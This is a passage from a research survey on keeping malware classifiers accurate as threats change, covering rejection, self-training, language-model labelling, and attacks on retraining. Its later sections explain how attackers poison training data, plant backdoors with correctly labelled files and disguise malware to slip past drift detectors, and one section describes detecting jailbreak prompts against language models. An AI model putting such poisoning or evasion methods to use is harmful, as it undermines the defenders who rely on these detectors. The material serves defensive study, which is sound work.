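Analysts can also examine doubtful files instead of letting the classifier decide, as in the rejection policy that Pendlebury and colleagues tested. Rejection is meant to prevent errors by the current classifier, but the analysts' verdicts can also be used as training labels to improve the next version, as in selective labelling.

Early work sought better measures of uncertainty. *Prescience* (Deo, Dash and colleagues, 2016) used Venn-Abers predictors, which calculate two probabilities for each file, one as if it were malicious and one as if it were benign. A wide gap between the two means there is little evidence for classifying the file. In a test on about 90,000 samples, the method could identify when models were becoming obsolete.

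Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, turned doubt into a rule for rejecting files. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, made the method faster and renamed it Transcendent. It works in three steps:

1. Set aside some labelled files and measure how unlike its own class each one is.
2. When the classifier gives a verdict on a new file, find the share of set-aside files of that class that are at least as unlike the class as the new file. This share is the verdict's credibility.
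3. Reject the file if its credibility is below a threshold, which can differ between malicious and benign verdicts.

If the classifier classifies a new file as malicious and only 3 of 100 set-aside malware files are as unusual as that file, the credibility is 0.03. This is below a threshold of 0.10, so the file goes to an analyst.

Jordaney and colleagues had to retrain the classifier once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their own data. Splitting the training data into ten parts and setting each aside in turn took about 36 hours. The original test was also too easy because it simulated drift by joining two different datasets. By one common measure, the training and test malware differed almost four times as much as in five years of natural drift.

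Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years without retraining. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the apps they kept while rejecting less than 15%. The ten-part version raised the average F1 score over the four years from 0.48 without rejection to 0.95 on the kept apps. Thresholds on the classifier's ordinary probabilities raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53.

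The score of 0.95 excludes the hardest apps, which the classifier rejected and left for an analyst. Two simpler versions of the method had an F1 score of zero on the rejected apps, which means they correctly flagged no malware among them. The researchers conclude that every rejected app would have been an error, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that are correctly let through, so the classifier could still have been right about some of the rejected apps.

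The researchers expected the 15% limit to send about 20 apps a day to analysts, well below their capacity of 80, but it sent an average of 26. The dataset contained only about 140 apps a day, so analysts would have had to examine nearly one in five. At that rate, a store that received 10,000 apps a day would send analysts almost 1,900 of them. The share also rose every year as the classifier aged. If 26 apps arrive each day and analysts clear 20, about 2,200 will be waiting after a year.

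Rejection can miss new malware for the same reason uncertainty sampling can. For linear classifiers such as Drebin, the paper suggests treating a file as more unusual the closer it lies to the boundary between the classes. New malware deep inside the benign region then gets high credibility and isn't rejected.

### Is low confidence a good guide to errors?

All these methods except random choice and CoreSet need a measure of confidence or familiarity that stays reliable as malware changes. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence measure on Hypercube, a collection of Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The classifiers trained on the 2021 apps, then received 400 new labels a month. Each month, the researchers counted how many of the classifier's errors were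 among the 400 apps with the lowest confidence.

They also simulated rejection, with a threshold meant to send 400 apps a month to analysts, and measured F1 on the remaining apps. The table shows some of the results. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and DRMD learns to classify and reject at the same time.

| Classifier and confidence measure | F1, all apps | Errors among the 400 least certain apps | Change in F1 after rejection |
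|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 0.435 | 30.6% | +0.1 points |
| DeepDrebin, ordinary confidence | 0.385 | 30.3% | −7.4 points |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 0.384 | 26.7% | +7.0 points |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner's network, ordinary confidence | 0.391 | 27.4% | −13.3 points |
| The same network, penalty against neighbours | 0.391 | 17.2% | +4.1 points |
| CADE, distance from known classes | 0.383 | 18.0% | +4.2 points |
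| Random choice | – | 11.7% | – |

No method found even a third of the errors. A month with 4,000 apps and an 8% error rate would have 320 errors. With 400 labels, the best methods would find about 100 of these errors, and random choice would find about 30.

Among the 1% of apps closest to a known class, where CADE should have been most reliable, it got 16.8% wrong, about twice its overall error rate. Chen, Ding and Wagner use a penalty to select apps. The chance that it ranked an error as more doubtful than a correct verdict fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, slightly worse than random ranking. However, Herzog and colleagues trained the network without family names and chose its training labels by ordinary uncertainty, so this was not a full test of the original method.

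A label can also improve a classifier whose verdict was already right, for instance by confirming a verdict that rested on weak evidence, so a method that finds few errors may still choose good training examples. Herzog and colleagues show that most errors never reach an expert. But they did not compare classifiers trained on uncertain apps with classifiers trained on random ones, so their results don't show that uncertainty sampling wastes labels.

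Rejection lowered the F1 score for nine of the 16 combinations, which can happen even when the classifier was wrong about many of the rejected apps. Suppose a classifier catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.50. It then rejects 35 apps: 20 correct detections, ten false alarms and five misses. Although 15 of the 35 verdicts were wrong, F1 on the remaining apps drops to 0.38, because losing 20 correct detections outweighs removing the errors. Analysts would restore those detections if they examined the rejected apps promptly. Until then, the operator has to decide whether to block the apps or let them through.

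The size of the queue was also hard to control. The researchers reset each threshold every month using the previous six months of scores, but one version of CADE still sent 23.6% of apps to analysts when the target was 11.7%, and most other methods sent too few.

Every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on Hypercube, even with 400 labels a month, more than a tenth of all arrivals. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on the older apps that Chen, Ding and Wagner had used, where scores stayed almost level and reached 0.93. The label savings measured on those older apps may therefore greatly overstate the savings on harder data.

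A team can guard against the classifier's confident mistakes by spending part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen files. If a new family makes up 1% of incoming files, 300 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one member. If it makes up 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 labels, so random labelling only works for common families. The random labels can also serve as test data.

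### Getting more from each label

When labels are scarce, a team can also change how the classifier learns from them. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a system that can start recognising a new malware family from about ten examples. It assigns Windows malware to families and doesn't have to tell malware from benign files.

FARM's neural network reduces each file to 32 numbers, so that files from the same family lie close together. FARM puts any file that is too far from every known group into a buffer. Once at least ten files in the buffer form a dense group, FARM stores their average as a prototype of a new family and assigns later files to the nearest prototype. It retrains the network only after collecting 100 examples of the new family, because an update based on a few files could be unstable.

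The researchers trained FARM on eight families and introduced eight others one at a time. The average F1 score on the new families was 0.85 with the prototype alone and 0.94 after retraining. Extra labels helped little at the prototype stage. In a separate test, FARM had to tell five new families apart, and its accuracy was 71% with one example of each, 81% with ten and 82% with 20.

FARM flagged 84% of the files from new families as unfamiliar, but only 20% of those from the vobfus family. Vobfus often installs malware from two families that FARM already covered, and its files looked similar to theirs. With only the prototype, FARM found 45% of the vobfus files. Retraining raised that to 98%, but an operator might wait a long time for retraining to happen. Only 98 of the 500 vobfus files had looked unfamiliar, and retraining needed 100, so it presumably relied on files that FARM had already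 matched to the prototype.

In the same comparison, CADE recognised 96% of the new files and FARM recognised 84%. But only 64% of the files CADE flagged were new, compared with 84% for FARM, so experts would have spent more of their time on familiar malware.

Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, try to keep old labels useful for longer. A classifier may learn patterns that identify only old malware. For example, if many old samples contain long runs of instructions that reserve storage space, it may treat such runs as a sign of malware and miss newer samples that lack them. Their method trains three networks together. The first turns a program's control flow, the possible paths through its code, into a list of numbers. The second uses that list to predict whether the program is malicious, and the third uses it to predict whether the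 program is old or new. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, so it keeps features that indicate malware in both periods and discards those that only reveal a program's age.

Li and colleagues collected Windows malware from March to September 2024. They trained on March to May, added a few labels from July and tested on August, then did the same with labels from August and a test on September. Although they chose which files to label at random, 200 labels a month gave about the same accuracy as ordinary classifiers trained on three quarters of the test month's own files, which included 1,000 to 1,200 malware samples. They call this a fivefold saving.

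A fairer comparison is with a classifier that also starts from the old data and continues training on the new labels. It needed 500 labels a month to reach the same accuracy, two and a half times as many. That accuracy was 77% to 79%, far below what an operator would want. The benign files had no dates and came from the same collection throughout, so the test did not include drift in benign software.

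Li and colleagues also question tests that hold back one family and treat it as new, as the FARM experiments do. They found that files from different families in a popular Windows dataset were often very similar. When they regrouped the files to make the held-back group more distinct, the accuracy of one conventional classifier fell by up to 5.8%, while their own method lost about 0.5%.

Teams can produce some useful examples without new expert work by encrypting malware they have already labelled, because the labels will still be correct. When Li and colleagues encrypted the September malware with a common tool, accuracy fell for every method they tested. Adding 20 encrypted files to 100 ordinary new ones in the training data raised their method's accuracy on the encrypted malware by 11%.

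## Can the classifier or another model supply the labels?

A classifier can retrain on its own predictions, a method called self-training, if nearly all of them are right to begin with and attacks change gradually. Under those conditions, self-training matched full labelling in a test on attacks against language models. On malware, simple versions of it did worse than no retraining. Language models can supply predictions too. One system that uses them went a year without new labels, but its language model raised too many false alarms when it judged files on its own.

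### How a mistake gets into the next version

Self-training starts with a classifier trained on human labels. Each month, a program then repeats these steps:

1. Score all new files with the current classifier.
2. Accept its confident verdicts as labels. With a threshold of 0.9, a file that scores at least 0.9 counts as malicious and one that scores at most 0.1 as benign.
3. Leave out the files in between.
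4. Retrain on the old files and the newly labelled ones, and use the new version next month.

Suppose again that a file from a new malware family scores 0.02. Uncertainty sampling would only skip it, but self-training adds it to the training data as benign. A second file from the family might have scored 0.15 before retraining, which is too uncertain to accept. After retraining, it scores 0.06 and is also added as benign. Researchers call this self-poisoning. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would not prevent it, because the first file's score of 0.02 would still be accepted.

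Self-training can still teach a classifier something new if old and new signs of malware overlap for a while. Suppose old malware requests permission A, and some new samples request both A and B. The classifier confidently flags the new samples because of A, and retraining on them teaches it that B is suspicious too. It can then catch later samples that request only B. If malware switches from A to B all at once, no sample requests both, so the classifier can't learn about B this way.

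### How far self-training can follow a gradual change

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out how fast errors can build up. Their main result concerns linear classifiers that try to keep every example at least a distance m, the margin, away from the boundary between the classes. Let s be the farthest that any example moves between two rounds of self-training. If s is smaller than m, then with high probability

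new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − s/m) × old loss + small terms

This loss is at least as large as the error rate. The small terms account for the limited number of examples and the errors that even the best linear classifier would make.

If examples move by half the margin each round, the loss can grow fourfold each round. Ignoring the small terms, a loss that starts at 0.1% is guaranteed to stay below 26% after four rounds, but after five the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The researchers also constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two rounds, so some exponential growth is possible even with unlimited data.

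Under the formula, retraining more often can either lower or raise the worst-case loss. Suppose examples move by 0.9 of the margin over a year. A single round at the end can multiply the loss by 20, two equal rounds by 13 and three by 23. With fewer rounds, examples move further between them, but each extra round can copy more errors. Even without drift, self-training can add to the loss in each round, while an unchanged classifier would perform as well as before. Results on real data may be much better than these worst cases.

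Kumar and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female students in school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest portraits raised the latter figure to 77%, and self-training through the years in chronological order raised it to 84%.

A test on handwritten digits is more relevant to malware. When the researchers rotated the digits a little further each round, up to 60 degrees, self-training reached 88% accuracy on the most rotated ones, compared with 32% for the unchanged classifier. When they skipped the intermediate angles and instead mixed in a growing share of strongly rotated digits, self-training reached only 33.5%. A new malware family often arrives in this second way, as a growing share of files that look nothing like the old ones. The theory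 also assumes that the share of malicious examples stays constant, which is not true of real traffic.

Self-training also needs regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data and so pushes the classifier to change. Without it, a flexible classifier can fit the labels it has just predicted without moving its boundary, because it already agrees with them. In a separate comparison on the gradually rotated digits, accuracy was 84% with regularisation and 46% without it.

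### Opposite results on malware and jailbreaks

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* tested self-training on the same Windows and Android files that it used to compare selection rules. One version used a single confidence threshold for both classes. The other used separate thresholds in order to accept more malware verdicts. These are the average F1 scores on the Windows files, with the false positive rate held at 1%:

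| New files with accepted labels | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.603 | 0.585 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.598 |
| 60% | 0.557 | 0.546 |
| 80% | 0.561 | 0.560 |

All of these are below the static model's 0.663. On Android, self-training also scored below the static model in all 16 settings, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point.

Self-training did help when people labelled a few files first. Experts labelled 1% of new Android apps or 2% of new Windows files, and the classifier retrained on those labels, then labelled some of the remaining files itself. The best combinations of human labels and pseudo-labels beat the same human labels alone. But the study tried several pseudo-labelling methods and amounts and picked the best by their test scores, which favours the combinations. In some months of the Windows data, the pseudo-labels made the classifier slightly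 worse. The benefit also shrank when people labelled more files.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into answering requests it should refuse. The study collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. Its detector was a small language model, trained on one month of human labels and then retrained every week on all its own predictions, including the uncertain ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as when it was retrained with correct labels for every prompt. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

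The difference is most likely due to how accurate the two classifiers were at the start. At a false positive rate of 1%, the static jailbreak detector caught 98% of attacks, while the static Windows classifier caught only 57% of malware. The jailbreak detector would therefore mislabel roughly 11 of 1,000 prompts if about 166 were jailbreaks, and the Windows classifier would mislabel about 220 of 1,000 files if half were malicious. A confidence threshold removes some of those errors, but not the malware that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

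The jailbreaks also changed slowly. The researchers generated 3,000 of the 3,900 by pairing a different harmful request each time with one of only 76 templates. They drew the templates according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so popular ones kept recurring. The Windows files, by contrast, changed abruptly because they included the deliberately harder malware of 2018.

### What happens with a worse start

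Piet and colleagues repeated the test with only one week of human labels at the start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Starting labels | Retraining | Static model | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
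| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Self-training lost much of its value when it began with only one week of labels, and almost all of it when updates were also monthly. At a false positive rate of 1%, all three of these self-trained versions did worse than the static model. Retraining on correct labels made up for the short start on all of these schedules. With a full month of starting labels, monthly self-training did as well as weekly on the last month of data, so the interval mattered mainly when the starting classifier was weak. The researchers ran each variation only once, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

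The type of model also mattered. With a smaller language model, self-training raised recall from 93.5% to 94.6%, and correct labels raised it to 99.7%. When the researchers froze the original model and retrained only its final layer, self-training lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while correct labels raised it to 99.9%. A team that switches to a model that needs less computing may therefore need human labels again.

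A rule for choosing which files people should label does not carry over to self-training either. Piet and colleagues retrained each week on only the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the static model's. The classifier's own labels are most likely to be wrong on doubtful cases, which is where an expert's label is most useful.

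The attackers in this test did not know about the detector or try to evade it. When the researchers tested two kinds of automatically generated jailbreaks that were missing from the training data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. Self-training would probably have done little to close this gap, because it would have labelled most of these attacks as ordinary prompts.

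For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt gets a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The detector then inserts ten other harmful requests into that text and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five different types of harm. It caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks that produced harmful answers. The researchers consider its 1% false positive rate too high for automatic labelling, but analysts could check its alarms and add the confirmed attacks to the training data.

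### Stricter rules for accepting labels

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and the classifier catches 50 of them and wrongly flags five benign apps. If it is retrained on all its own verdicts, half the malware among these apps will be labeled benign. The MORPH system (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by selecting malware and benign verdicts differently. It picks malware verdicts at random from those with a confidence above 0.6, then takes an equal number of the most confident benign verdicts. In this example, it would accept at most 55 of each. It gives human labels and its own labels equal weight in training, so that the original examples continue to offset errors in the new labels.

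On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, MORPH raised the average F1 score by 4.07% over the static model. On Windows files from 2017 and 2018, the gain was 0.83%. An older system, DroidEvolver++, retrains five linear models on the labels they jointly assign. Its average F1 score on the Android apps was 23%, compared with 54% for MORPH, and it did worse with its updates than without them.

MORPH can also reduce the need for human labels. When the researchers replaced every second monthly round of 100 human labels with self-training, performance stayed about the same with half as many human labels. But they doubt that full automation is possible, because if a new family is so different that the classifier labels none of its members correctly, an expert has to label examples of it.

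ADAPT, a later system by Alam and colleagues, adjusts its thresholds every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × old threshold

ADAPT updates the thresholds for malware and benign verdicts separately. If the old malware threshold is 0.70, the average confidence of this month's malware verdicts is 0.60 and λ is 0.2, the new threshold is 0.68. As the classifier's confidence in its malware verdicts falls, ADAPT accepts less certain ones. In the tests, the starting thresholds were between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware and between 0.96 and 0.98 for benign files. ADAPT also trains the classifier on blends of different files, which makes it less overconfident.

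The table gives F1 scores for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The column for earlier methods shows the best score among four methods, some of which used classifiers other than XGBoost.

| Test files | Static model | Best earlier self-training | ADAPT | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–21 | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, 2013–18 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
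| Windows, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| Windows, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| PDF, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

ADAPT beat the static model on all five datasets. On the newer Android apps, it closed about half of the gap between the static model and one trained on correct labels. On the 2018 Windows files, it beat the model trained on correct labels, probably because that model was trained without ADAPT's blending and other additions. But self-training can also fail badly. On the same Windows files, an earlier method, an adaptive random forest, ended up flagging 92% of the benign ones.

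Differences in timing and false positive rates may partly explain why self-training helped in the Windows result but was worse than nothing in the other study, which used the same collection. ADAPT started in January 2018, after the jump to harder malware, whereas the other study started in 2017 and had to handle that jump. ADAPT's false positive rate also rose from 3.6% to 4.5%, while the other study held it at 1%. MORPH still made a small gain despite facing the jump, so the rule for accepting labels probably matters too.

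ADAPT needs more human labels than its description suggests. For the Android tests, the researchers chose its settings using correct labels for the six months after the training period, which covered more than 11,000 apps in the newer collection. An operator with those labels would train on them, but the static model in the comparison was not trained on them, so it looks weaker than it needed to be. ADAPT also labelled more and more benign apps as malware over time, especially after about four years.

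Self-training added little to the F1 score when humans labeled a few well-chosen apps. In a separate experiment on the newer Android apps, XGBoost scored 0.625 with 50 random labels a month. Labeling the 50 apps it was least certain about instead raised the score to 0.813, and adding ADAPT raised it to 0.817. On the older apps, ADAPT raised the score from 0.887 to 0.894. It cut the share of malware missed from 16% to 10%, but more than doubled the false positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. The researchers tuned this experiment separately, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

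*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses a different model to supply the labels. This network treats each program as a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte. It trains on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together, to learn features they share, and then labels the new files. LFreeDA discards labels with low confidence and those of files that lie far from the rest of their class. A second network trains on the remaining labels, but its input is the possible paths through each program's code.

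On Windows malware from 2024, this method came within 4% of the accuracy of full labelling and did about as well as an earlier method with 300 human labels. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before, so the test included new families as well as gradual change. The method worked best with at least 244 samples of each class, and it did worse than the earlier method on a dataset where some classes were much smaller. An expert may therefore still need to label a new family with only ten samples.

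### A language model that writes detection rules

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, used a language model to avoid retraining for a year. Their system uses sandbox reports, which record actions such as creating files or contacting a server. They had reports for about 91,000 Windows files, 50,000 of them malicious. They trained on the reports up to September 2019 and tested on those from the following 12 months.

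Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the reports on 4,307 known malware files and wrote nearly 14,000 rules for recognising their behaviour. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that worked properly and matched none of 7,006 benign files. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour, so that near-copies would not count twice. The rules' verdict on a new file is benign if no rule matches, malicious if more than six groups match, and uncertain otherwise.

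Trident combines this verdict with that of conventional decision trees, which examine the file without running it. If the two disagree, Gemini reads the report and casts the deciding vote. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the trees' confidence decides, but this happened for only 1.2% of files. These are the averages over the test months:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score |
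|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Rules, with Gemini for doubtful files | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

Without any new labels, Trident did slightly better than trees retrained monthly, which received labels for only a random 1% of each month's files (about 65 files). The test shows that Trident can replace a small labelling budget, but it did not compare Trident with full labelling.

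The combination worked because its parts made different mistakes. In the first test month, the trees missed 50% of malware from new families, while the rules with Gemini's help missed 24%. The difference was below five percentage points from February to August 2020, then widened again. The rules missed malware that crashed or stayed inactive in the sandbox, which the trees could detect from the file itself.

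Gemini was not accurate enough on its own. In a sample of 1,000 reports, it recognised 96.2% of malware but also labelled 8.8% of benign files as malicious. If 1% of 10,000 files were malicious, it would raise about 96 correct alarms and 870 false ones, so nine in ten files that it labelled as malware would be harmless. In one case, it labelled a properly signed program as malware partly because the program changed internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned this behaviour into a rule, the rule matched 158 of the 7,006 benign files. Checking each rule against known benign files before using it made the model's knowledge useful.

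### Foreknowledge and running costs

Gemini 3's training data extends to January 2025, years after the malware in the test appeared. That data may include descriptions of these files. It may also include information about which kinds of behaviour stayed common after 2019, which would have helped the model write rules that lasted.

To check for memorisation, Saul and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 malware samples from 2026. A newer version of Gemini with the same training cutoff wrote rules from 4,307 of them, and the rules caught 93.9% of the other 589. Rules alone caught a similar share, 94.2%, in the main test, so memorised files probably don't explain the recall.

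The check does not settle the more important claim, that Trident stays accurate as malware changes, because the samples used for writing rules and those used for testing them were not separated by months. It also contained no new benign files, so it could not measure false alarms on current software, and it did not include Gemini's own verdicts on doubtful files. A convincing test would use rules written now and left unchanged for a year.

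Trident also saves expert labels by running every file in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more per file. At five minutes each, the roughly 6,600 files a month in the test need about 550 hours of machine time to save 65 expert labels. This may suit an organisation that already runs its files through sandboxes, but one that receives 10,000 files a day would need about 35 sandboxes running around the clock. Saul and colleagues suggest handling the easy files by other means first. They give no price for the language model queries, but limit their number by querying Gemini only when the trees and the rules disagree.

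### Language models as annotators

Trident uses the language model's verdicts directly. It is cheaper to have a language model label training examples, then run a small, fast classifier trained on them. This can work well where nobody is trying to deceive the model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which several language models labelled 48,330 texts for media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained only on these labels did about as well as those trained on expert labels, and better than the language models.

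A classifier can be more accurate than the model that labels its training data if that model's errors are random. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, most labels for any kind of text are still right, and the classifier can learn the correct pattern from enough examples. More examples don't correct errors that always fall on the same kind of text. *GuardPhish* (2026) used five language models to label whether prompts asked for help with phishing. Individual models wrongly flagged between 5% and 26% of harmless prompts, mostly ones that discussed phishing for education or defence. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to block those prompts too. Majority voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. The models agreed with the final labels 86% to 97% of the time, but this partly reflects agreement among themselves, since their own votes decided those labels.

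Expert tasks with many possible labels are harder still. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict which attack techniques a software vulnerability makes possible. They had expert labels for 1,207 vulnerabilities and added up to 984 labelled by a language model, whose agreement with the experts was only about 0.39. No amount of these extra labels reliably improved the classifier, and adding nearly 1,000 made it worse at recognising rare techniques. Adding more expert labels improved every measure.

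In their first two attempts, a single run had suggested that the added labels did harm, and an average of five runs had suggested a small benefit. They had used the test data to choose when to stop training, so each score was the highest of dozens of noisy measurements. When they corrected this and repeated the experiment, the benefit disappeared. Identical runs could differ by as much as 0.05 on one measure. Gains of a point or less from pseudo-labels, including some of those reported for malware, are similarly doubtful unless they hold up over several runs and datasets.

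People can also check some of a model's labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites methods that combine a language model's labels with selective human review. For malware, the review should include some randomly chosen files that the model confidently labelled as benign. Even if experts find no mistakes in 300 of them, 10,000 such files could still include up to about 100 malicious ones.

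## How can attackers exploit the retraining process?

Retraining lets attackers influence the next version of a classifier, because some of its training files come from them. They can plant misleading files in the training data (poisoning), set off or avoid drift alarms, flood the queue of files awaiting expert labels, and time their attacks between updates. Researchers have demonstrated several of these attacks in simulations, usually with a single update and attackers who know much about the system. Much less is known about the harm over years of retraining.

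### From evasion to poisoning

Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, considered attackers who change their malware either to evade the current classifier or to make later evasion easier. They warned that an attacker could imitate harmless files so well that the two classes overlap in the training data. Retraining on the same features can't separate the classes again. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that people then have to examine files by hand to find new features.

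Sethi and Kantardzic argued that adversarial drift differs from ordinary drift because only the malicious examples change, and attackers change them to defeat the deployed classifier. Their Predict-Detect system classifies with one model and keeps another hidden, so the second may still detect attackers who learn to fool the first. On simulated attacks, the system detected drift and recovered quickly with labels for less than 6% of the data on average. But those attacks only tried to evade the classifier and did not poison its training data.

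Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied attackers who inject false data to imitate drift. In a stable period, this can trigger a needless and harmful update. During real drift, contradictory examples slow the classifier's adaptation. Even if experts recognise the false examples, they have already used part of the labelling budget on them. An outlier filter may catch isolated false examples, but a large, consistent group of them looks like a genuine new pattern. Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector to resist such attacks, assuming that false examples usually make up only a small part of the data.

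Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed why that assumption matters. They studied methods that choose each new version by minimising

error on the new data + penalty for moving away from the old version

Suppose a classifier has a single setting, now at 0, and a setting of 10 would fit the new data best. Retraining minimizes the squared distance from 10 plus a penalty on the squared distance from 0. If the two terms have equal weight, the new setting is 5. If the penalty weighs nine times as much, the new setting is 1. A heavy penalty limits the damage from poisoned data, but it limits adaptation to real changes just as much.

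Hu and Duan proved that if attackers poison a fixed share of all updates with a consistent shift, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the classifier will settle on the right answer. The poison is statistically indistinguishable from a real change. If attackers poison only a limited number of updates, a check that compares successive updates can find and reject the bad ones. But the proof assumes that the clean data don't drift. If they do, as they can in security, the same check might reject an update that the classifier badly needs.

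### Poison with wrong labels and with right ones

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) altered malware so that it still worked but looked more harmless, then added it to the training data of a Windows malware detector. When the altered samples made up 2.85% of the training data and were all labelled benign, recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. When they were labelled correctly, performance stayed stable.

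Most of the lost recall probably came from a higher threshold. The false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector still had a 99.2% chance of scoring a random malicious file above a random benign one. Lowering the threshold to restore the old false positive rate would likely recover much of the recall. Larger proportions of more heavily altered files, between 5% and 7%, reduced recall by less than two points.

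Attackers may not need access to the labels to get them wrong, because early antivirus votes and self-training can both label new malware benign.

As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues trained three models on different kinds of features and admitted a file to the training set only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, though other altered files had done more damage. It also kept out 15.5% of unaltered files, so a team that collects 1,000 of these a week would have to discard about 155 or pay experts to check them. The rejected files would probably include many new kinds of malware, since models trained on older files tend to disagree about unfamiliar ones.

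Attackers can also poison training data with correctly labeled examples. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier attack on a spam filter. The attackers filled their spam with words common in wanted mail. When these messages made up 5% of the training data, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked a lot of wanted mail. Miller, Hu and colleagues expect the attack to fail against a filter that sets aside messages unlike any known spam.

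A backdoor is harder to notice. Attackers add a distinctive pattern to harmless files, which experts correctly label benign. If the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, it will label malware with the same pattern benign, while its accuracy on other files hardly changes.

How long poisoned data affects a classifier depends on what the team does with old data. Some systems store earlier examples and reuse them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a wrong label in that store does damage at every update. But a classifier that learns only from new examples may forget old malware, and *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers could exploit this by bringing old malware back.

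### Fooling the drift detector as well

When analysts check the files that a drift detector ranks as least familiar, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how hard this is with Windows and Android malware. They used a small neural network as the classifier and either CADE or Transcendent as the detector. In most tests, analysts checked the 500 least familiar files of a later month, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier predicted that the malware was benign and the detector did not rank it among those 500.

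The simulated attackers knew a tenth of the training files and used them to train imitations of the classifier and of CADE's network. They then looked for a single change that would disguise any malware. They could only add to a file's features, because removing features might break the program. On Windows they could alter 17 of 2,381 features, and on Android they could add up to 500 of 16,978.

The table shows how often the disguised malware fooled the classifier without any poisoning. In the last column, the attackers had also poisoned the training data with harmless files that carried the same change, 1,000 of them on Windows and 4,000 on Android. They designed all these changes using their imitation of the classifier.

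| Change allowed | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, up to a quarter of a feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, up to half of a feature's range | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Poisoning added little when the attackers could make large changes, because those fooled the classifier anyway. It helped most with small changes on Android.

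With CADE, larger changes to a file could make the whole attack less successful. They produce combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, so CADE places the file far from the benign class and sends it to the analysts. Transcendent was more vulnerable to large changes because, in this test, it treated any file far on the benign side of the boundary as familiar, even if it resembled no harmless file. On Windows, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation of files than when it used a separate network's. A drift detector therefore protects better if it does not depend on the classifier it checks.

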